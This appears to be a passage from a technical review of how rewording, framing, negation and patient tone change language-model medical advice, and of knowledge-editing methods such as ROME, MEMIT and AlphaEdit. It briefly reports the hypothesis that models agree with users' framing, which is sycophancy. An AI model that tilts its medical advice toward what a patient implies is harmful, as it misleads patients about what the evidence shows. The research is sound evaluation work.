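| Cost | Is caffeine worth the money for asthma? | Is caffeine not worth the money for asthma? |
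| Second opinion | My doctor says caffeine will work for asthma. What do you think? | My doctor says caffeine won't work for asthma. What do you think? |

There were twelve such pairs of single questions, as well as a four-turn conversation in a positive and a negative version.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't one of the eight models, judged what each answer implied about a fixed medical outcome. One such outcome was the share of patients whose fatigue improves with the drug amantadine, compared with a placebo. The possible verdicts were "higher", "lower", "same" and "uncertain", and two answers agreed if they got the same verdict.

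Yun and colleagues call mismatched verdicts contradictory conclusions, which is too strong for some of them. "Higher" and "lower" contradict each other, but "same" and "uncertain" may both describe a small trial that found no clear effect. The agreement rate counts the two mismatches equally.

The researchers also didn't systematically check the judge's verdicts by hand. On a related and probably harder test, which asked for the conclusion of several trials at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct option out of five 66.7% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would lower agreement whether or not the framing changed, so they may explain some of the overall disagreement but probably not the difference between the two conditions.

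### How much disagreement the framing added

The table compares opposite framings with the control, two answers to the same positive question.

| Questions | Agreement, same positive question twice | Agreement, opposite framings | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Single questions only | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Four-turn conversations only | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |

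Answers disagreed in 28 of every 100 pairs with opposite framings, compared with about 24 of every 100 when the question stayed the same. Changing the framing therefore added only about four disagreements per 100 pairs. Most of the disagreement would probably have occurred anyway, because of random decoding and inconsistent judging.

The result can sound larger when expressed as an odds ratio. The odds of agreement are the number of pairs that agree divided by the number that don't. They fell from 3.2 to 2.6, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.80. The odds therefore fell by about 20%, but the share of pairs that agree fell by less.

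Framing could produce an average difference of four points by reliably reversing the verdict on about one question in 24 and leaving the others alone, or by slightly changing the odds on every question. For example, suppose each question has two possible verdicts, and a model gives the more common one 86% of the time under positive framing and 80% of the time under negative framing. Two answers to the positive question will then agree 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and answers to opposite framings will agree 72% of the time (0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20). The model favours the same verdict under both framings, but slightly less consistently under the negative one.

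Drawing two answers to each negative question as well would have helped to separate these possibilities. Without that comparison, some of the four points could come from negative questions being harder to answer consistently. There is probably some real effect, since agreement was lower with opposite framings in all eight models and for every type of question. The drop was largest for "How effective?" and "How ineffective?".

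Paired answers cited nearly the same trials whether or not the framing changed, and a standard measure of similarity in meaning fell by no more than 0.03. A user or developer who checked only the citations would therefore miss most of these differences.

### Whether opposite framings are paraphrases

"Does caffeine work for asthma?" and "Does caffeine not work for asthma?" can be answered with the same information, although the second is an unusual way to ask. Asking whether a treatment is good and asking whether it is harmful are less equivalent, because a treatment can relieve symptoms and also cause side effects. Correct answers to those two questions could cite different trials and both begin with "yes".

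In the questions about a second opinion, the patient also supplies different information. A doctor who has examined the patient and advises against a treatment may know something that the trials don't cover. A model could reasonably become more cautious about the treatment for this patient, as long as it describes the trials the same way.

Correct answers to both framings should therefore give the same account of what the trials found and how certain the findings are. The Cochrane review of amantadine for fatigue in multiple sclerosis, for instance, included five trials with 272 patients. The trials were of poor quality and reported small, inconsistent improvements. A good answer should explain this both to a patient who hopes the drug works and to one who fears it doesn't, even if the rest of the advice differs.

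The judge's question is about this shared account, but it is less suitable for questions about harm or cost. An answer that rightly focuses on side effects may not mention whether fatigue improves, and "uncertain" would then be a reasonable verdict. The efficacy questions mostly avoid this problem, and agreement was lower with opposite framings there too.

Yun and colleagues compared the answers only with each other, not with the conclusions of the Cochrane reviews, so their results don't show which framing led to more accurate answers. The researchers suggest that models may be agreeing with the user, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether the verdicts moved in the direction the question implied.

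### Longer conversations and plainer words

In the four-turn conversation, the patient first asks how effective or ineffective the treatment is, then mentions a friend's experience and many online testimonials. In the third message, the patient concludes that they should or shouldn't have the treatment and asks the model to confirm that it is safe or dangerous. In the fourth, the patient thanks the model for its advice and promises to follow it, even if the model never gave that advice.

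Opposite framings lowered agreement by 7.7 points in these conversations, more than twice as much as in single questions. The difference grew as the conversation went on for most models, but not for GPT-5.1 or one version of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model.

By the last turn, the two conversations contain different testimonials and earlier replies as well as differently framed questions, and a small shift in the first reply can affect the later ones. This part of the experiment is therefore closer to a test of persuasion. The drop in agreement is still a concern, because testimonials don't change what the trials found.

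The researchers expected framing to matter more when patients used plain language. They simplified the medical terms in 363 reviews and repeated the efficacy and effectiveness questions. For example, "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". Opposite framings lowered agreement from 75.5% to 71.9% in plain language and from 76.1% to 71.5% in technical language. The size of the drop did not differ significantly between the two styles.

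The trial abstracts may have helped here by supplying the precise terms that the plain questions lacked. In an ordinary retrieval system, a vaguer question could also bring up different documents. The researchers compared positive with negative answers within each style, not plain with technical answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patient and a doctor who ask the same thing in different words get the same answer.

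### Stricter rewording of clinical questions

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change directly. They took 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o-mini reword each one in ten ways. Some rewordings swapped clinical terms for everyday ones, and others expanded abbreviations or reordered sentences. The answer options stayed the same.

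The researchers kept a rewording only if at least two of three entailment models classified it and the original as implying each other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the rest, leaving 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings. This standard of equivalence is much stricter than opposite framings can meet, although only one clinician did the final check.

The sixteen models had 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so random decoding did not affect the answers. On average, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed a model's answer. The reliability gap ("worst-case instability" in the study) ranged from 15% to 37%.

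The 15% was for the smallest general model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on MedQA. It answered only 29% of those questions correctly, while guessing among five options would give 20%. Its gap was narrow partly because it was often wrong however a question was worded.

Seven of the medical models have a general counterpart of similar size from the same family. The larger pairs gave these results on MedQA.

| General model → medical model | Accuracy in the original wording | Change in the share of rewordings that altered the answer | Reliability gap |
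| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → MedQwen 2.5 7B | 49% → 52% | +5.2 points | 18% → 32% |
| Qwen 3 8B → Qwen 3 Biomedical | 56% → 72% | +3.9 points | 32% → 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → MedLlama 3 8B | 66% → 51% | +3.8 points | 26% → 29% |
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral | 38% → 36% | −0.4 points | 27% → 28% |

Medical training greatly improved the accuracy of Qwen 3 but didn't make it more stable. On DiagnosisQA, three of these four medical models were slightly more stable than their counterparts, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Across all fourteen comparisons, only the 5.2-point increase for MedQwen had a p-value below 0.05, and one result like that among fourteen could easily be due to chance. With about 100 questions in each set, the tests could also have missed real differences of several points. The study doesn't show that medical training makes models less stable,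 but it gives no reason to rely on such training for stability.

Rephrasing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones caused the most changes, while expanding an abbreviation or switching from active to passive voice caused fewer. The effect of everyday language seems to conflict with Yun and colleagues' result for plain language, but their models could read the technical terms in the abstracts, while these models had only the question.

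Some of the instability also came from compressing the models to save memory. Rewording changed 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on DiagnosisQA when the model was compressed and 3% at full precision. Most other models changed less. The sixteen models are far smaller than the leading ones, and none could reason step by step in this test.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, found similar instability in pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope. They asked four models multiple-choice questions about tumour slides, though one model was text-only and couldn't see the slides. Paraphrasing a question changed the answer in 8% to 23% of cases, depending on the model. Accuracy didn't detectably change, so gains and losses must again have roughly cancelled out.

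SlideChat, a model built for pathology slides, was the most stable of the four. In a separate test, it answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. The general model it was built from answered only 43.5% correctly without the slide, so SlideChat had apparently learned to predict the answers from patterns in the questions. Like the larger MedGemma model, which often kept its answer when shown a blank image, SlideChat may be stable partly because it ignores the image.

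### The tone and style of patients' messages

Real patients' messages vary more than strict paraphrases do. They contain typing mistakes, and some sound frightened or unsure. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) examined how such features affect medical advice in *The Medium is the Message*. They changed each of about 200 messages in nine ways. Some of the messages came from invented cancer patients and others from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions.

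One patient with skin cancer reports a rash and asks whether the treatment caused it. In the "uncertain" version, the patient only thinks they have a rash and adds words like "perhaps" and "maybe". The "colourful" version begins with "Oh god". Other versions change the patient's gender, add typing errors or extra spaces, or put everything in capitals.

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages. The smaller Llama model then classified every reply, including its own, by whether the reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The researchers sampled repeated answers to the original message and subtracted the variation among those answers. The table gives the remaining effect on advice to manage at home, averaged over the four models.

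| Change to the message | Advice that changed | Wrong advice to manage at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colourful language | +12.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Uncertain language | +9.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Gender swapped | +7.8 points | +5.1 points |
| Typing errors | +7.0 points | +1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 points | +3.1 points |
| All capitals | +5.4 points | +2.9 points |

The right-hand column shows how often the changed message led a model to recommend home care when clinicians had judged that the patient needed more than that. This reflects possible harm better than disagreement alone does. Advice on whether to see a clinician changed less, by about 3 points on average. Overall accuracy didn't change, so the models must also have corrected some of their earlier mistakes.

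Changes of tone aren't strict paraphrases. A patient who says they think they have a rash gives slightly different information from one who says they have a rash, and a doctor might ask more questions. Changes to capitals and spacing don't alter the information. The researchers also tried deterministic decoding, but that check adds little support because they assume in the text that unchanged messages produce no changes in advice, while their table gives a figure of 24% for those messages.

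In a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge a new set of cases with similar changes of gender and tone, and tested five newer models. No physician saw two versions of the same case. Most models were more likely than the physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and changes to the message often increased that tendency. The earlier models had more often reduced care. The direction of the error evidently depends on the models and cases, so an emotional message won't necessarily lead to too little care.

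GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone became more colourful. To check whether the changes had altered the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. Accuracy still fell by about 3.5 points on average for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 13 to 14 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

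The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points on these cases, largely because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians agreed with themselves. The comparison shows that models changed their advice when doctors saw no reason to, but it doesn't fairly measure how much steadier doctors are in general. MedGemma-27B, the one medical model, lost only 1.3 points but started with the lowest accuracy.

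### Members of the public using chatbots

All these experiments used templates or altered texts, and nobody acted on the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use with a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a medical scenario, such as a sudden severe headache or a cold, then had to name the conditions they had in mind and decide what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

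Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

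Much of the loss came from poor communication between people and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. The models' responses included a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Both problems would remain even if a model responded identically to every paraphrase.

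Tests with simulated patients didn't predict these results well. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores were unrelated to how difficult real people found each scenario. This is a reason to be cautious about studies in which a model writes the patients' messages, including most of those above.

Participants who used a model tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, but so did the control group. The study therefore found no sign that these models led people to choose worse care than their usual sources did. But it can't rule out harm to real patients, who may be in pain or frightened and may describe their own symptoms better or worse than those in a written scenario. The researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, and newer models may generate better questions.

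An average can also hide a dangerous reply. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment, in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A patient who followed the second advice could die. It is unclear whether the difference in wording or random decoding caused the different advice. Sending each message to the model many times would have shown which was responsible.

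## Editing one stored fact and testing it with negation

Llama 3 completes the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". Knowledge editing can change that answer to "English" by altering a few of the model's weights. Darrieux was a French actress, so the new answer is false. Researchers often test editing with false facts because a model is unlikely to have learned them already, so any success must come from the edit.

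In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made edits like this one and then added "not" to the end of the prompt. On some datasets, the models usually still answered "English". The researchers conclude that editing exploits shortcuts in a model instead of giving it new knowledge. Whether they are right depends on how an edit works and how an unedited model responds to the same "not".

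### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). They first used causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. This technique runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every hidden state.
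2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, the answer depends on information in that state.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights). Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP output at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention output. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers then carries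 the result to the end of the prompt.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact often isn't the layer where editing works best. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model had stored the original fact in the edited layer.

### Writing a new value with ROME

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, and the second, W, turns that list into the MLP's output. ROME treats W as a lookup table, where the input list is a key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value stored under that key. For the Darrieux edit, k is the list that enters W when the model processes the last token of "Darrieux". The text before the name slightly changes this list, so ROME averages it over 50 short random prefixes.

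ROME then searches for a new value, m, by adjusting the MLP's output at "Darrieux" step by step until "English" becomes the likely answer. The weights stay fixed at this stage. The search is also designed to keep the model's completions of "Danielle Darrieux is a" the same, so that the model still describes her as an actress.

Finally, ROME changes W so that the key k produces the value m. Many changes would achieve this, and ROME chooses the one that least disturbs other keys. It collects a sample of keys from Wikipedia text as the columns of a matrix K and summarises them as C = KKᵀ, where the raised T swaps rows and columns. If W already fits the stored keys and values as well as any matrix can, the task is to find the change Δ that satisfies:

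minimise ‖ΔK‖², subject to Δk = m − Wk

The first part measures how much the outputs for other keys move, and the second ensures that the edited key gives its new value. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard method for a minimum with a condition attached, gives ΔC = λkᵀ, so Δ = λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Putting this into the condition gives λ = (m − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The edited matrix is therefore:

W′ = W + (m − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

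The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

For example, suppose keys and values have two numbers each, W and C are both the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and m = (0, 1). The unedited matrix returns (1, 0) for k, so the edit has to shift the output by (−1, 1). The formula gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the shift |
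| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar key | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

A key similar to the edited one receives most of the shift. This helps if the key comes from the same name in a different sentence, since the edit then carries over to new wordings, but it does harm if the key belongs to another French actress. The matrix C reduces the shift for keys that are common in the sample. In the example, C is the identity matrix because the sample contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding three copies of (0.8, 0.6) to the sample would cut that key's share of the shift from 0.8 to 0.38.

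Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built of 21,919 false facts. They counted an edit as effective if the new answer became more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, with one edit at a time, edits were effective on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was still more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer was equally effective on the original prompts but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

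The researchers intended ROME for studying how models store facts, and they describe its limits. Each edit works in only one direction. If an edit changes what a model recalls about the Space Needle when given its name, the model needs a second edit to recall the name when given the new fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same one-way recall after ordinary training. An edited model can also produce false details that fit the new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

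### Many facts at once

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends ROME to thousands of facts. With the new keys as the columns of K₁, and the shifts that they need as the columns of R, the change to a layer is:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C also includes a factor that sets the weight of the old keys. MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones, whereas ROME requires the new key to give exactly its new value. With the numbers above, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway to the target, to (0.5, 0.5).

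MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The first layer is meant to supply a sixth of the required shift, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer supplies the rest. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave scores that were all about 50%, no better than choosing randomly between the old and new answers.

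Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the trade-off between new and old facts. They take keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, K₀, and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then removes every other part of the change, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The outputs for the protected keys therefore stay the same. If (0.8, 0.6) were the only protected key in the example, AlphaEdit would let the change act only along the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8), and the protected key's output would not change. In a real model, few directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit also lets the change act along nearly unused ones, which makes the protection only approximate. Another term protects earlier edits, which matters when a developer makes many in a row.

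### Adding "not" to the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods of this kind, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each of four datasets, they edited 2,000 facts in batches of 100. They gave all nine methods AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits. In their main results, they counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the new one.

They then compared prompts ending in "is" with prompts ending in "is not". After "is not", there is no single right answer, but the new answer, "English", contradicts the edit. The table shows how often models edited with MEMIT gave the new answer.

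| Dataset | Llama 3, "is" | Llama 3, "is not" | Qwen 2.5, "is" | Qwen 2.5, "is not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 93.4% | 72.2% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% | 88.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 45.6% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 58.0% | 14.8% |

The researchers also reversed the test. They edited models to answer "English" after "is not", then asked them to complete the version of the sentence ending in "is". Llama 3, edited with MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, gave the new answer 81.5% of the time.

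Liu and colleagues infer that the words between the name and the answer hardly matter. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which adding faint noise to a picture of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. They think the results call the whole approach into question, because finding the easiest way to make a model produce "English" does not require the model to learn when "English" would be wrong.

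The study reports that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but its results for Wiki-CounterFact don't fit this claim. On that dataset, the methods made Llama 3 give the new answer 65% to 78% of the time after "is" and only 4% to 8% of the time after "is not". The study also describes the error rates on this dataset as usually higher than on the others, but its table shows the opposite.

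A second scoring method makes the Wiki-CounterFact result harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues also measured how often Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and with "is not" the rate was 76% to 81%. Negation therefore stopped the model from giving the new answer but usually didn't make the old one more probable. The model may have continued "is not" with an ordinary word such as "known", as many sentences do. Both answers would then have been unlikely, and a slight difference between their probabilities would mean little.

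The scoring method can also change which editing method looks best. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compares four methods on GPT-J, making 16 edits at a time. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first with 86.6% when scored by comparing the probabilities of two answers, but last with 31.2% when scored by whether each token of the expected answer was the model's first choice. The unedited model already scored 61.4% on the first measure, partly because some questions test facts that should stay the same.

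### The same key before "is" and "is not"

Part of the result on negation follows from the design of these models. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state, the key and the output of the edited MLP at "Darrieux" are the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore adds the same push towards "English" in both cases, and only the processing of later tokens can counteract it.

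This also explains much of the result of the reversed test. An edit made with "is not" uses the same key as one made with "is", and only the target value differs. Since that value has to produce "English" despite the "not", it will probably also produce "English" when the "not" is removed.

However, the same argument applies to facts that nobody has edited. The hidden state at "Darrieux" that leads an unedited model to "French" is also the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. Every model of this type has to handle "not" after it has begun to recall the fact. The negation test can therefore be evidence against editing only if edited facts do worse on it than unedited ones.

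### How unedited models handle negation

Liu and colleagues don't report how unedited models did on the negation test. The closest comparison is in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), who asked eight unedited models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They measured how often a model changed its answer when the question was negated, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the negation. The table shows how often six of the models gave the same answer to both questions.

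| Unedited model | Same answer repeated under negation |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

The 71.1% for Llama 3.1 is almost the same as the rate for Llama 3 after MEMIT edits. On Multi-CounterFact, the edited model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the prompts ending in "is" and 69.4% of those ending in "is not". If every edit that produced the new answer after "is not" also produced it after "is", the model repeated the new answer despite the negation for 71% of the successful edits. On questions from RippleEdits, a dataset for testing edits, the unedited Llama 3.1 repeated its answer 86.5% of the time.

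These tests differ in important ways. Llama 3.1 is a later version than the model that Liu and colleagues edited, and Yoon and colleagues mostly used complete questions, in which "not" can come before the subject's name. Even so, models often give the same answer about ordinary facts when the prompt is negated, so a high "is not" rate doesn't show that an edited fact is any less part of the model's knowledge than the one it replaced. Models' trouble with negation also isn't new. Yoon and colleagues cite research on it from 2020, when BERT was still a standard model.

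A direct check would be to give the unedited Llama 3 the same "is not" prompts and count how often it answers "French" and "English". The rate for "French" would show how often the model fails to negate a fact it learned in training. The rate for "English" matters because a model that still stores French as Darrieux's mother language would be right to say that it is not English, so some of the 69.4% could come from the old fact rather than the new one. Yoon and colleagues also found that models tend to give particular replacement answers, such as Paris for capital cities. If English is a common replacement among languages, an unedited model might often produce it too.

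Yoon and colleagues examined what happens inside Gemma 3 12B when it changes its answer. Some attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) attend less to the words that carry the original answer. In one head, the share of attention on these words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it didn't. Other heads promote the right kind of answer, such as a city, and some MLP neurons promote a favoured candidate. The model only weakens the original answer and does not use it to work out what to exclude. The more confident the model is in an answer, the more often it repeats it.

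Editing could make negation worse, because ROME and MEMIT search for a value that makes "English" very probable, and a strongly supported answer needs more suppression when the prompt is negated. Finding out whether this happens would require testing the same facts before and after editing.

Training can greatly improve how a model handles negation. Yoon and colleagues amplified the change that "not" already produced in Gemma 3 12B's scores for possible answers until another answer scored higher than the original. They required a larger margin when the model was more confident in the original answer, then trained the model to match these targets. On new questions from PopQA, the training dataset, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On five other datasets, it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same.

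The training taught the model no new facts, yet the model handled negation better even in questions on other subjects. The main problem therefore seems to be how a model processes "not", which editing individual facts addresses only indirectly. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tried such editing with AlphaEdit, writing 1,000 facts into models in negated form, but the models improved only slightly on negated text.

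### Asking whether the new fact is true

In their second test, Liu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply only "True" or "False". A model that has learned the new fact should reply "True".

| Model and method, on Multi-CounterFact | Gives the new answer | Calls the new fact true |
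| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MEMIT | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 86.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 98.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 76.5% |

Here the researchers questioned the unedited models only to decide which statements to keep. They dropped a statement if the unedited model gave no clear verdict, or if its verdict was "True" both before and after editing. Every "True" in the score is therefore a verdict that changed from "False", so Qwen's 37.3% means that editing reversed its verdict on more than a third of the remaining statements. The edit clearly had an effect beyond the sentence used to make it, although it often failed to carry over to other statements.

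The test can't show that the model understood the new fact in those cases. A simple association between "Darrieux" and "English" could lead the model to call the statement true, and a model that called everything true would score 100%. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for lacking negative examples, but this test has none either. Asking whether Darrieux's mother tongue is French would have added one.

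After edits with the EMMET method, Qwen gave the new answer to only 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts but called 74.1% of the new facts true, which suggests that the editing may have made the model more inclined to reply "True" in general. The researchers' claim that every method does much worse on the true-or-false test also has exceptions. On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer 65.4% of the time and called the new fact true 65.8% of the time.

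The prompt may explain some of the difference on the other datasets. Each edit was meant to change how the model completes a sentence, but in the test the model has to give a verdict in a chat format. Models may also be inconsistent in this way about facts they learned in training. Asking an unedited model both kinds of question about such facts would show how much of the gap comes from editing.

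### Signs that the old fact survives

Studies that look for traces of the old fact more strongly support the view that editing is superficial. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a mask that selects some of the weights changed by ROME and MEMIT. A single mask reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and more than 70% of other edits. Applying the mask during editing reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%. The researchers conclude that edits suppress old facts instead of overwriting them, which would also explain why related facts don't change.

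The mask works by removing excess attention in the later layers. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that, in unedited models, negation reduces attention to the words that carry the answer. If an edit works by increasing attention to the subject's name, it counteracts the process that a later "not" relies on. That would explain Liu and colleagues' negation results more specifically than a general tendency to use shortcuts does, but the two studies examined different models and neither tested this combination.

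*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports a similar pattern, which it calls surface compliance. Editing methods score well because models reproduce the expected answers, but the underlying beliefs remain in place. Repeated edits also leave residues that make the model less stable and its earlier state harder to restore. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even a single edit makes a model less certain when the question's wording changes, so accumulated damage from thousands of edits can't be the only cause.

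These findings support a narrower conclusion than Liu and colleagues draw. An edit can reliably change a model's answer to a question, and often its answers to paraphrases of that question, while leaving the old fact in the model. That may be enough to stop a chatbot from giving an outdated answer, but editing is a poor way to remove dangerous or private information, because the original may still be recoverable.

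### Later editing methods

Recent work gives more support to the goal of editing than to the formulas that Liu and colleagues tested. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang et al. (2026) argue that researchers had underestimated ordinary fine-tuning as a way to edit models. Their version, which trains only a chosen part of the model, outperformed specialised editing methods by large margins. They used it for up to 100,000 edits and on models with up to 72 billion weights, without a loss of general ability.

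*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) addresses a problem visible in the two-number example, where a similar key automatically receives 0.8 of the shift. It gives each edit its own gate, which compares the current hidden state with a learned address and blocks the edit if the match falls below a threshold. The researchers train the addresses on paraphrases that should open the gate and on other questions about the same subject that shouldn't. For example, an edit to Darrieux's mother tongue should not change the model's answer about her employer.

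On three models and three datasets, ALOE produced the new answer for 95.5% to 99.9% of the original prompts but only 21.7% to 47.2% of paraphrases. It left 98.1% to 100% of unrelated answers unchanged. On Llama 3.1 8B, its gates opened to an average of 0.86 (out of 1) for the original CounterFact prompts and 0.06 for paraphrases. On the same model and dataset, AlphaEdit produced the new answer for 81.3% of paraphrases but left only 32.5% of unrelated answers unchanged.

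Li and colleagues didn't test negation. Their gates might handle it better than ROME does, because each address represents the whole request, not just the subject's name. But the gate would still open at "is", since the hidden state there is the same whether or not "not" follows. The result would depend on how much of the edit's effect at "is" reaches the next token.

Recent tests of editing also check longer answers for contradictions. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a reply states the new fact, then denies it and never returns to it. A reply that gave Darrieux's mother tongue as English, then said it was really French, would fail. The same edit could count as a success under the scoring Meng and colleagues used for ROME, which checks only whether "English" is more probable than "French" immediately after the prompt.

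## Correcting errors a model really makes

The Darrieux edit replaces a true fact with a false one, so its success is weak evidence that editing can correct a model's real errors. An edit that inserts a false fact must displace something the model learned correctly, perhaps from many documents. A real error may be a weak guess, or a self-consistent error that the model repeats in every sample.

Datasets of true facts have a different problem, because their makers often didn't check what the model already knew. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on questions from three popular editing datasets before any edits. The model already answered 37% of them correctly on zsRE, 47% on a set of recent Wikidata facts and 61% on WikiBio. ROME raised all three scores to about 96%, but those scores include answers that were right before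 editing as well as corrected errors.

### Editing only confirmed errors

HalluEditBench is a new benchmark that tests edits on questions a model got wrong. The questions are based on Wikidata facts, and each has only one right answer. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each made 12,600 to 14,400 errors, and the benchmark tests edits on about 2,000 per model.

One example is OpenAI's chief scientist. Jakub Pachocki replaced Ilya Sutskever in 2024, but a model trained on older data still names Sutskever. The benchmark gives each edit five scores.

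| Score | Example | What the edited model should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI? | Answer "Jakub Pachocki" |
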